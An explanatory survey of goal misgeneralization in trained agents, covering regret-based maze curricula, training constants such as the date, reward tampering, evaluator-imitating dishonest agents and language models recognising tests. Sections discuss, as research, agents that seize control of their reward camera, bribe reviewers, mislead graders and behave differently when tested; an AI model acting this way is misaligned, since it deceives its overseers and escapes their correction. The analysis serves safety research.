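An adversary that looks for levels where the policy earns little, without comparing this with what is possible, can select mazes in which walls seal off the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in these mazes, so a policy learns nothing from training on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this kind of adversary, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels it selected in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels, which have cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Regret avoids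 the problem because it is 0 in a maze that no policy can solve.

### Three grid worlds

Researchers call this kind of training unsupervised environment design. A "teacher" program chooses levels for a "student" policy by a score, such as the student's regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that environment randomization is the special case in which the teacher gives all levels the same score and so picks at random.

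Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted three of the tasks that Langosco and colleagues used, all set in 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with none and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which plain randomization worked |
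|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained by plain randomization still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They had kept their abilities but learned the wrong goal.

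The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates between training the policy on stored levels and drawing new levels from the training distribution, which it stores if the policy's regret on them is high enough. The other method, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored levels and keeps the changed versions if the policy's regret on them is high. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting square but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

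Both methods need to estimate regret, which requires estimating how much reward the best policy would earn in a level. One estimate uses the highest reward the agent has earned there, and the other uses an exact solver written for each world.

With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished the two goals, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact solver was the most reliable, learning the intended goal in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

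Plain randomization used 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds, in batches of 128 steps per level, or about 1.6 million levels. If 1 in 100,000 levels distinguished the two goals, only about 16 of these would do so, far too few to affect an ordinary training run. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but it can keep a high-regret level and make copies with different walls until such levels fill much of the store.

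Extra training was a poor substitute. With cheese on a dish and a share of 1 in 1,000, plain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps, as one would expect if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left it behind what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million. (The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, since they also had to play levels just to score them.)

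Designers can't rely on the thresholds in the table in other settings. In the dish world, the policy received the dish's position in six separate channels and the cheese's position in only one. When the researchers supplied the dish's position in one channel too, even plain randomization was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. The extra channels made plain randomization much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse, while the regret-based methods did about equally well either way. The share of distinguishing levels needed therefore depends on how strongly the network is biased toward the proxy. In CoinRun, 2% was enough.

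When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 squares of one maze, some agents trained by regret-based search failed to collect it from certain squares. The order of training may also matter. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that an adaptive teacher keeps changing the mixture of levels from which the student learns. The adversary is rewarded for moving the cheese only once the mouse ignores it, and by then the mouse may already be seeking the corner. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents that trained to reach one object and then another continued to value features of the first object, even when these were irrelevant to the second task. The grid-world results show that regret-based training can largely overcome an early goal of this kind, but not that it removes the goal completely.

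### When distinguishing levels never occur

When the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution is 0, level replay cannot find any. The main version of ACCEL cannot create them either, and both methods produced agents with the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then gave ACCEL a freer editor, which could put the cheese on a random square or switch the numbers of keys and chests. With this editor, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the training distribution contained no such levels. An editor that introduced distinguishing levels at the training distribution's rate would not have helped in that case, because it would have introduced none.

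This result is easy to overrate, because somebody had to write the editor's instruction to move the cheese, and a designer who thought of that could have randomized the cheese's position from the start. Still, designers have to do less to set up the editor than to choose a good training distribution. They must include the cheese's position among the things that can change, but they don't have to suspect that it matters or decide how often to change it. An editor that can alter every number in a level's description would cover features that the designers represented in the program but left fixed through oversight, though not features that the description leaves out.

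Reading the policy itself can reveal a missing feature. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a small decision tree, in a room where the goal was always in the top right corner and a patch of lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution for that exact room. Tests with the goal and the lava in new places confirmed this, though the agent got stuck, which is more a failure of ability than of goal. Large neural networks are much harder to read than a small tree.

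### The difficulty of measuring regret

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL did worse than plain randomization when it estimated regret from the agent's own best result. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Its best result is 1 and its usual result is about 1, so the estimated regret is close to 0, although the true regret is close to 2. The adversary then discards the levels that would have corrected the agent. This hurt ACCEL more than it hurt level replay, apparently because ACCEL could edit levels and so follow the misleading estimates further.

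The exact solver avoids the error by checking all 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests. Most real tasks have no such solver. Designers who could calculate the best possible result in any situation would already have solved much of the problem they were training the agent for.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) look for better estimates of regret to improve agents' abilities in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They study mazes with a locked door and a key. Only a few random mazes require the key, because in most the agent can walk around the door. They argue that common estimates of regret miss these hard levels, either because they favor levels where the agent does better than expected or because they need at least one good attempt. They also find that methods based on replaying random levels fail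 as mazes get larger, because random draws then rarely produce a useful level.

Mead and colleagues' own estimate compares the highest reward that the agent's value network predicted at any point with the reward that followed. This might expose a corner-seeking mouse whose value network predicts a reward at the corner, where none arrives. But the value network can predict just as much reward in an unsolvable maze, so they set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. A mouse that always walks to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so this rule would discard the levels that reveal its goal.

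The same difficulty affects "learnability", the score that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses, which equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. The score is 0.25 for a mouse that finds the cheese half the time, 0.09 for one that stumbles on it one time in ten, and 0 for one that never gets it. Scores based on the agent's own successes are therefore most useful while the wrong goal is still weak or the mouse still wanders, and least useful once the mouse pursues the corner efficiently.

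Another option is to compare the agent with other agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) searches simulated football situations for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong trained policy. In about 90% of the situations it found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, which in one case shot into its own goal. The search shows that regret can guide the choice of levels outside small mazes, but the faults it found were failures of ability. This kind of comparison would reveal a wrong goal only if the other agent didn't share it. For example, two mice that both run to the corner earn the same reward, so the regret measured between them is 0.

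An adversary can also exploit a poorly designed score. In *PROWL* (2026), an adversary searched for situations where a network mispredicted what would happen next in its environment. When largely unconstrained, the adversary found large errors mainly by thrashing the camera about, and training on these errors transferred poorly to other situations.

### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 compares a policy with the best one for the designers' written reward, so it is useful only if that reward is right in the levels the adversary picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that written rewards may be wrong in unusual cases. Searching by regret can make such an error more harmful. Suppose the program that detects cheese also responds to yellow sponges, and one maze in 100,000 contains a sponge and no cheese. The error would hardly affect training under plain randomization.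 But a mouse that ignores the sponge earns 0 where it could have earned 1, so a regret-based adversary would select these mazes and train the mouse to go to sponges.

The proof also assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. The best it can do is guess at random, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5. A mouse that does this has the lowest achievable worst-case regret as long as its regret is at most 0.5 in every other level, even if it misses the cheese half the time in mazes where the cheese is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for this gap, and suggest refining the training objective so that the agent keeps improving in the other levels.

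Designers must also be able to train in the levels that separate the goals. This is easy in a simulator that produces a maze in a fraction of a second, but much harder when every trial takes time or money. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) argue that an endless supply of generated levels is impractical when the teacher can interact with the student only a limited number of times. They train a generative model to supply some of the missing data, which reduces the number of interactions but does not check whether the reward is right.

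Under these conditions, a good enough search solves the problem of distinguishing levels that are merely rare. Plain randomization fails when only 1 in 100,000 levels is distinguishing, but the adversary needs only to find a few such levels and recognize their regret. It can't find levels outside the space it searches. For instance, a mouse that will switch to the corner in 2027 has a regret of 0 in every maze the adversary can build before then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that if no distinguishing level is accessible before deployment, designers may need a different approach, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

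## Features that stay the same throughout training

The date is a training constant that designers know about but can't vary. A search run in 2026 can't produce a maze built in 2027, however much the designers spend on it. Shah and colleagues list a few of the many other constants, as of 2022: there was no major world war, clean water was cheap in developed countries, and quantum computers had not replaced ordinary ones.

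In one hypothetical example, an assistant learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. The goals "arrange meetings where Alice wants them" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" led to the same behavior then. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call, but an assistant with the second goal tries to persuade her to go out, even telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

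The designers of this assistant could have written practice conversations set in a pandemic if they had thought of it. Other features stay constant even after designers have thought of them, for one of three reasons:

- Varying the feature costs too much. If a task lasts ten years, each attempt at it takes ten years.
- Varying the feature is too dangerous. Nobody will let a half-trained system run a real power station to find out what it does when the cooling fails.
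- Training can't happen without the feature. All training comes before the deployment that follows it, and the reward always reaches the system by some route.

Cheaper computing can make it possible to vary features that stay constant because varying them is too expensive, and a good simulator can stand in for some situations that are too dangerous to create. Neither helps with a feature that is inherent to training. Some features are constant for more than one reason. For example, a company may be unable to afford a training run with a billion interacting copies of its system, and may also consider it too dangerous to try.

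### Date and elapsed time

Two goals can start to favor different behavior just because an episode lasts longer. In a small grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while monsters remain.

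One agent trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In such short episodes, "prefer shields to apples" and "prefer shields to apples while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same behaviour. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. It did lose some interest in shields once the monsters were gone, so its goal lay somewhere between those two preferences.

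An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes. Training episodes could therefore be shorter than the test, as long as they included some time without monsters. Starting some 25-step episodes with no monsters would probably have worked too, since elapsed time mattered only because of what had happened by then.

Designers can use this more widely by starting episodes in the states that a long run would produce. For example, they can start an office assistant with a year's worth of old messages or a nearly empty budget. The method fails when nobody knows what a long run produces. It also fails when the goal depends on the number of steps itself, because a mouse that can count might still leave for the corner at step 201.

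The date is harder to vary. Designers can set the clock forward and write practice tasks dated 2030. This would expose a goal that depends on what the clock shows, provided the system can't tell that the date is false. But those tasks contain only the designers' guesses about 2030. If the goal depends on something nobody foresaw, the tasks won't include it. Training again in 2030 would help with that year, but the same problem would remain for 2031.

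### Scale

If every mouse trains alone in its maze, the goals "eat the cheese" and "get more cheese than any other mouse" lead to the same behaviour. But in a maze with ten mice, a mouse with the second goal may spend its time blocking the others.

Designers can put ten copies of a system into one environment, or a thousand, but the cost rises at least in proportion. If they stop at a thousand, any goal that differs from the intended one only above that number fits the training equally well. They can at least check whether behaviour changes between ten copies and a thousand. A steady trend is some evidence of how a million copies would behave, though this assumes that nothing new happens between a thousand and a million.

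Scale also includes how far a single system's actions reach. An agent that buys ten sacks of flour for a bakery has no influence on the price of flour, so it would choose the same supplier whether its goal was "buy flour at the going price" or "make flour as cheap for us as possible." An agent that buys ten million sacks could bankrupt a supplier in order to buy its stock, which would serve only the second goal. Designers can simulate a market in which large orders move prices, but they have to decide how the other traders respond, and some of those traders may be AI systems that don't exist yet.

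Shah and colleagues suggest that such systems could set off one another's failures. A change in a feature that had always been fixed might cause a few systems to fail. Their failures would make the world less like what other systems had trained on, which might cause more to fail. A laboratory that trains one system at a time would not see this, even if each system did well in its own tests.

### The system's own capability

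Training can't reward or penalize a system for something it never manages to do. Shah and colleagues showed this with an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more trees are left standing, so the best policy spares trees when they are scarce. The agent keeps learning as it acts, and nobody resets its environment.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Every improvement in its chopping raised its reward. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" were both consistent with this experience. Once the agent could fell trees faster than they grew back, it cleared most of the 256 copies of the world it was running in, and for a long time its reward was close to zero. Eventually it learned to chop very little when there were fewer than seven trees.

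This case differs from that of the date. The environment allowed every tree to be felled from the start, and a perfect learner would have discovered that the two goals differ on whether to do so. The goals never had the same best policies, so they were not goal-environment ambiguous. While the agent was still clumsy, the same improvements served both goals. A limit on a system's ability can therefore hide the difference between two goals until the system becomes more capable, even if no feature of the environment stays constant.

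Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects something like this on a far larger scale. He predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans have and chimpanzees have not. He thinks their alignment, roughly their pursuit of the intended goal, will predictably fail to carry over to those domains.

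If a system's abilities grow in steps, its designers can adapt its training to each new ability, provided that the first misuse is visible and can be undone. A large jump in ability makes both less likely. For example, if a system becomes able to fell the last tree this month, its designers can train it next month in forests with one tree left. The tree-chopping agent recovered in much this way, but only because new trees slowly grew in the empty world. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the rate of regrowth in an empty world to zero. The agent again felled every tree, and no amount of further training could have brought them back.

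Another reply is that goals may carry over more smoothly than Soares expects. The agent that collected too many shields had partly learned when to stop, although its training included almost no time without monsters. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, presents the case that "alignment generalizes farther than capabilities" alongside Soares's claim. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and its conclusions are mostly pessimistic. The reply about steps assumes close supervision, since somebody has to notice the first misuse.

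Designers can also give a system a choice that it can't yet create for itself. Instead of waiting for a system that can crack a password, they can leave one in a file and reward the system for not using the password. This covers abilities that designers foresee, but not plans that only a more capable system would think of.

How often new abilities expose a wrong goal is an empirical question. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for estimates of how many features that stay fixed during training cause goal misgeneralization when they later change, and for studies of how the problem changes with scale. Their examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is, because they designed many of them to go wrong.

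### Whether the consequences are real

A system that learns to run a power station will do most of its learning in a simulator. Its training then fits both the goal "keep the plant safe" and the goal "keep the plant safe in exercises". The designers can make the simulator more accurate and some of the consequences real, for instance by connecting the system to one pump on a test bench. They won't let it cause a real accident in order to penalize it. Training can therefore include many large simulated consequences and many small real ones, but none that are both large and real.

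Training in a simulator may even work against the goal that designers want. A system that cared only about real accidents and knew it was in a simulator would have no reason to close a simulated valve. It would earn little reward, so the learning algorithm would change it. A system that treated the simulated plant as if it mattered would earn more, but that reward wouldn't show whether it would treat a real plant the same way.

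Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and then fly real passengers safely. They already wanted to avoid crashes before they entered the simulator, so it only has to teach them how. The comparison would be reassuring for a system that already had the intended goal when its simulated training began, but less so if the designers are relying on the simulator to supply the goal.

### The signal and the state it reports

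Designers have to detect whatever they reward, and the system could pursue the result of the detection instead of the thing detected. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that proposes changes to software. Programmers compare the proposals and merge the good ones. The goals "write changes that do what people asked for" and "get people to click the merge button" lead to the same behavior as long as writing useful code is the best way to get a click. A much more capable system might find it easier to steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the details of their story implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

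The programmers in this story judge the code correctly throughout training, so they reward the right thing. The goal is still ambiguous because "bring about the state" and "bring about the signal that reports the state" call for the same behavior whenever the signal is accurate.

Changing the environment can't remove this ambiguity the way moving the cheese removed the earlier one. To separate the two goals, designers would need a level in which the signal is high and the state is bad. If they let the false signal count as reward, they teach the system to pursue it. If they correct it, the learning algorithm receives the corrected number, and the goal "make the corrected number high" fits the training perfectly. No such correction can rule out the goal "make the number that finally enters the learning algorithm high", because it matches the training reward by definition in every possible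 environment. Only the inductive bias of the learning method, or evidence from outside the reward, can count against it.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based an argument about very advanced agents on this ambiguity in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter explain their central example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. All the agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which number matters by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as reward, which refutes the idea that reward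 depends on the box.

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the box over the camera.
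4. Experiments that distinguish the two cost it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

From the first four assumptions, Cohen concludes that the agent will run the test and then pursue the number the camera records. The other two imply that this leads to disaster. An agent that tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people, and people need that energy to grow food.

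A simple calculation shows how the assumptions about planning, bias and cost work together. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to the camera hypothesis, N the number of future rewards it cares about, g what it would gain per reward by controlling the camera, and c the cost of the test. If the test is conclusive and the agent can then take control, testing is worthwhile when

p × g × N > c.

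If p is one in a billion and N is 5, the left side is at most 0.000000005, so the agent shouldn't run the test. If p is 0.1, g is 0.4 and N is a million, the left side is 40,000, so almost any test is worth running.

Critics have most often attacked the first assumption. The interviewer raised Alex Turner's objection that trained systems do not optimize reward. The learning algorithm uses reward to select one policy over another, and the selected policy need not contain any idea of reward. Human evolution seems to be an example, since it selected people for how many descendants they left, yet few people make that their aim.

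Cohen answers that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent can then interfere with that observation. He thinks humans are an exception because evolution is slow and can only select on what has really happened. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on imagined cases of that kind.

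This answer is persuasive for agents that keep learning from feedback while they work. It is weaker for a network that receives no reward after its release, because such a network may have learned any goal that led to good performance in training. Cohen accepts that a system trained for one narrow task may never reason about its reward.

The assumption about rational planning can also fail, and Cohen says he has designed an agent for which it does. He has also designed a pessimistic agent, which keeps every hypothesis that explains its past fairly well and judges each plan by the lowest reward that any of them predicts. Under the box hypothesis, the agent gains nothing by covering the box, so it would have little reason to try.

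An agent's work determines whether it starts with a strong bias. Cohen thinks a chess program would be biased enough to be safe, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on Earth simulates a board and passes on the result. But an agent that deals with cameras and computers every day already has the concepts that the camera hypothesis requires, so that hypothesis adds very little complexity.

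The interviewer suggested that designers could put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a way to mark those rewards as false, such as a button, and that the agent could then believe that reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. This exception makes the camera hypothesis a little more complicated without changing the box hypothesis. With enough exceptions, an agent might never take the camera hypothesis seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this can work. The approach would have to work by biasing the agent against the camera hypothesis, since the rewards marked as false never contradict the amended version.

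A short experiment uses up little of the time that matters to an agent that cares about a long future, but much of it for an agent that cares only about the next five rewards. Cohen thinks an agent concerned only with the next hour is unlikely to try to take over the world. He adds that designers should ask how long it would take such an agent to tamper with the clock, because if the hour never officially ends, the agent has a long future to care about.

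Designers can make the assumptions about power false more easily than the others. In one of Cohen's proposals, the person who gives the rewards sits in a sealed room with the agent. The agent can only display text, and it counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still flatter or mislead that person. The ambiguity between state and signal remains in full, but the agent has far fewer ways to act on it.

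Cohen regards ordinary goal misgeneralization as a failure to keep hypotheses open. A mouse that finds the cheese and the corner in different places should try one, see whether it gets a reward, and adjust. Designers might therefore try to prevent corner-seeking by building agents that test their hypotheses. But an agent can only learn the result of a test through the reward signal, so the same habit that leads the mouse back to the cheese will lead a more capable agent to the camera.

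### Agents that imitate their evaluator

An agent can pursue a signal without interfering with it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers agents that answer questions about facts they cannot influence. An evaluator, either a person or a program, makes a best guess at the truth and rewards the agent if its answer matches that guess. An answer is honest if it states what the agent considers most likely. An agent that instead states what the evaluator believes is an "evaluation simulator".

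In the paper's example, an agent labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an engineer, the evaluator, checks the labels. Some faults are too subtle for her to find. An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

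Suppose that 100 pieces of code contain a suspicious pattern and that 90 of them are faulty. The engineer finds the fault in 30 and passes the other 60, as well as the 10 correct pieces. If the agent can't tell which faults she will find, it earns 30 rewards by calling all the code faulty and 70 by calling it all correct. It therefore earns the most reward by calling each piece correct while believing that the piece is 90% likely to be faulty.

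Random mistakes do less damage. If the engineer mislabels one piece in ten at random, she calls 81 of the faulty pieces and 1 of the correct ones faulty. The agent earns 82 rewards by calling every piece faulty, which is also the honest answer.

The designers might respond by leaving out every question that the engineer could get wrong. Theorem 5.2 covers this case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the most likely answer and giving the evaluator's answer. They have the same best policies throughout training but differ wherever the evaluator errs, so the lemma on goal-environment ambiguity applies. As in that lemma, "may" means that the outcome is possible and does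 not indicate how likely it is.

Together, the theorems leave designers with a poor choice about hard questions. If they include questions on which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, the most capable agents will reproduce those mistakes. If they exclude them, the training doesn't determine how the agent will answer such questions later. (Theorem 5.1 applies to almost all environments of a simple kind, in which the agent makes a single decision that affects nothing except its reward.)

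Better evaluators can grade more questions correctly. For example, astronomers calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified the planet. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. If astronomers had been training an agent that summer, they would have rewarded it for an answer that was wrong by a degree. After Galle's observation, they could have graded the same question correctly, but they would still have had to guess about everything beyond the reach of the telescope.

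The designers of the code-checking agent could do something similar by planting subtle faults themselves, so that they know the right label even when the engineer doesn't. An agent that imitates only the engineer would then lose reward, but one that reports both the faults the engineer would find and the faults the designers planted would not. This second agent would differ from an honest agent only on faults that nobody planted and nobody can find. Planting faults therefore leaves fewer questions on which the two might differ, but those still include the ones where people most need the agent's help.

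Another constant in this kind of training is that somebody grades the answers. An auctioneer can design an auction in which bidders do best by stating what an object is really worth to them, but this works only because the winner actually receives the object. A deployed language model usually gains and loses nothing by its answer. Its training can fit "answer honestly" and "answer honestly when someone will grade the answer" equally well. Designers can delay the grade or hide the grader, but they can't train the model on ungraded answers, because those produce no reward to learn from.

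Both theorems concern training that depends only on what the agent does. If designers could read an agent's beliefs from its network, they could reward the agent for reporting those beliefs. Shah and colleagues also recommend looking inside networks for cases where a system knows its behaviour is not what people intended. They warn that penalizing what inspection tools find might produce a system that evades the tools as well.

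## Policies that recognise which environment they are in

A policy can pursue an environment-conditional goal only if it can tell which environment it is in. A system that answers honestly only when someone will grade the answer needs some way to tell whether an answer will be graded, and a mouse that seeks the cheese in 2026 and the corner in 2027 needs evidence of the date. The agents in the yellow-line experiments had little evidence of their environment because they saw only the current picture. A policy with a memory has more, and a language model that reads long documents has more still.

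### One goal or two

A driver keeps left in Britain and right in France, but in both countries she wants to arrive safely. Her actions differ because the other traffic behaves differently. When a policy has an environment-conditional goal, its goal changes between environments along with its behaviour.

The distinction is hard to draw formally, because we can write any environment-conditional goal as a single reward function that depends on the outcome of the test. We can also describe the driver as having two goals, "keep left in Britain" and "keep right in France". Both descriptions predict the same driving on ordinary roads in those two countries.

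The two descriptions of the driver's goals make different predictions in Savoy Court, a short street in London where traffic keeps right. A driver who wants to arrive safely keeps right there too, while one whose goal is to keep left in Britain drives into oncoming traffic. In Japan, where traffic keeps left, "arrive safely" predicts that she will keep left, but the pair of goals makes no prediction. To tell the descriptions apart, we need a place where the country and the side of the road don't go together as usual. If the driver will never be in such a place, it makes no practical difference which description is right.

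Agents can also differ in whether they prepare for the switch. Suppose an episode runs from December 2026 into January 2027. A mouse that maximizes its total reward over the episode may leave some cheese uneaten in December to be near the corner at midnight on New Year's Eve. Another mouse might pursue cheese until midnight as though it would always want cheese, and only then head for the corner. Both fit the description "cheese until the end of 2026, corner from then on", and they behave alike in episodes that end before the new year.

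### Why varied training rewards recognition

The mouse that faced two identical doors had to guess because it could open only one. Suppose instead that it gets 100 tries in each level. The cheese stays behind the same door throughout a level, the left door in half the levels and the right door in the other half.

A mouse without memory has to treat every try alike. If it opens the left door with probability p, it finds the cheese 100p times in one kind of level and 100(1 − p) times in the other, which averages 50 whatever p is. A mouse with memory can open either door, remember what was behind it, and choose correctly from then on, so it finds the cheese 99.5 times on average. Training on both kinds of level therefore rewards the mouse for finding out which kind it is in.

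Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove general results of this kind in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They model a simulator as a set of M environments that differ in how actions change the state, for example because the friction differs. One of them matches the real world, but nobody knows which. Each training episode lasts H steps in an environment drawn at random, and the policy isn't told which one it is. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward, then ask how much less reward it earns in the real world than the best policy for the real world, a difference of at most H.

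The proof compares the trained policy with a simple policy that begins by experimenting. The simple policy tries actions whose effects differ between the environments, rules out the environments that don't fit the results, and then does whatever is best in the one that remains. Suppose it loses at most C in any environment. The trained policy does at least as well on average, so its average loss is also at most C. Since all M environments are equally likely and no loss is negative, the trained policy's loss in any one environment is at most MC.

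Let S be the number of states, and suppose the agent can always get from any state to any other in D steps on average. If any two environments differ by at least δ in the effects of some action, the loss is at most

O(D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴).

H appears only inside logarithms, so the loss hardly grows as episodes get longer. If some environments are nearly identical, the policy may never identify which one it is in. The bound then grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step is still negligible in long episodes. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H, as it did for the mouse that found the cheese only half the time.

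The theorem implies that a trained policy must do about as well as one that experiments and crosses off environments, though the policy may not actually work that way. The theorem also depends on the agent being able to recover from its experiments. If one wrong step could trap the agent for good, the loss could again grow in proportion to H.

Work on physical control supports the same conclusion. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems that no single linear controller without memory can keep stable, but one that uses past observations can. In *VIRAL* (2025), which trained humanoid robots in simulation, policies given their recent history consistently outperformed those given only the current observation.

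### A robot hand that inferred the size of its cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The policy learned entirely in simulation while a program gradually widened the range of conditions. By the end, the simulated cube's size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of normal. The policy's network had a memory but did not receive these values.

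The researchers trained a second, small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode, but over 80% after the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less to how this policy turns the cube.

A finer test divided the range of sizes into eight equal intervals, so an observer starts with three bits of uncertainty. The policy's memory provided about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, and the remaining uncertainty then levelled off at about two bits. Akkaya and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy stores only the information it needs.

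The policy also used what it stored. Its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory after the tenth flip, it slowed down and then recovered. When they left the memory intact and changed the physics, it also became more likely to fail, probably because it was still acting as the old physics required.

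In a related task, where the hand had to turn a plain block, the researchers compared four policies trained with increasing amounts of randomization. They could read the block's size from the policy's memory with 68% accuracy for the least randomized policy, rising to 75%, 79% and 83% for the others. This is fairly direct evidence that randomization encourages policies to recognise their environment. However, the policies with more randomization had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the increase.

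The hand adjusted its movements to the cube, just as the driver adjusts to the traffic, but its goal stayed the same. It also learned to recognise features that varied in training and affected its reward. Whether the cube was simulated or real never varied, because every training episode was simulated. A memory that tracks size and friction might still carry some information about that difference, for instance if a real cube behaved unlike any simulated one.

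### When a small detail decides the goal

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. They found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often choosing between them for no apparent reason. They tentatively explain this as "implicit goal conditioning", in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues.

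An agent may learn to switch goals based on some feature of its environment, even though nobody designed it to. An observer who doesn't know the feature would see only erratic behaviour. Running each level many times could show whether the behaviour is random. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 60% of the time overall. If it does so in about 60% of the runs of each level, its choice is probably random. If it always goes to the cheese in some levels and never in others, some feature of the levels determines its choice, and the designers can look for it.

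*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a milder effect in an agent that moves around a grid, where a key influenced the agent's route but didn't replace its goal. When a locked door blocked its way, the agent always fetched the key and reached its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a version with two paths, the agent favoured the one with the key and picked it up 67.3% of the time.

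### How well language models recognise tests

Developers test language models before releasing them, so it matters whether a model can tell a test from real use. Researchers usually call this "evaluation awareness", but they define the term differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) applies it to models that distinguish the two settings and adapt their behaviour accordingly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the ability to distinguish them, whether or not the model then changes its behaviour. The second definition is more useful here, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

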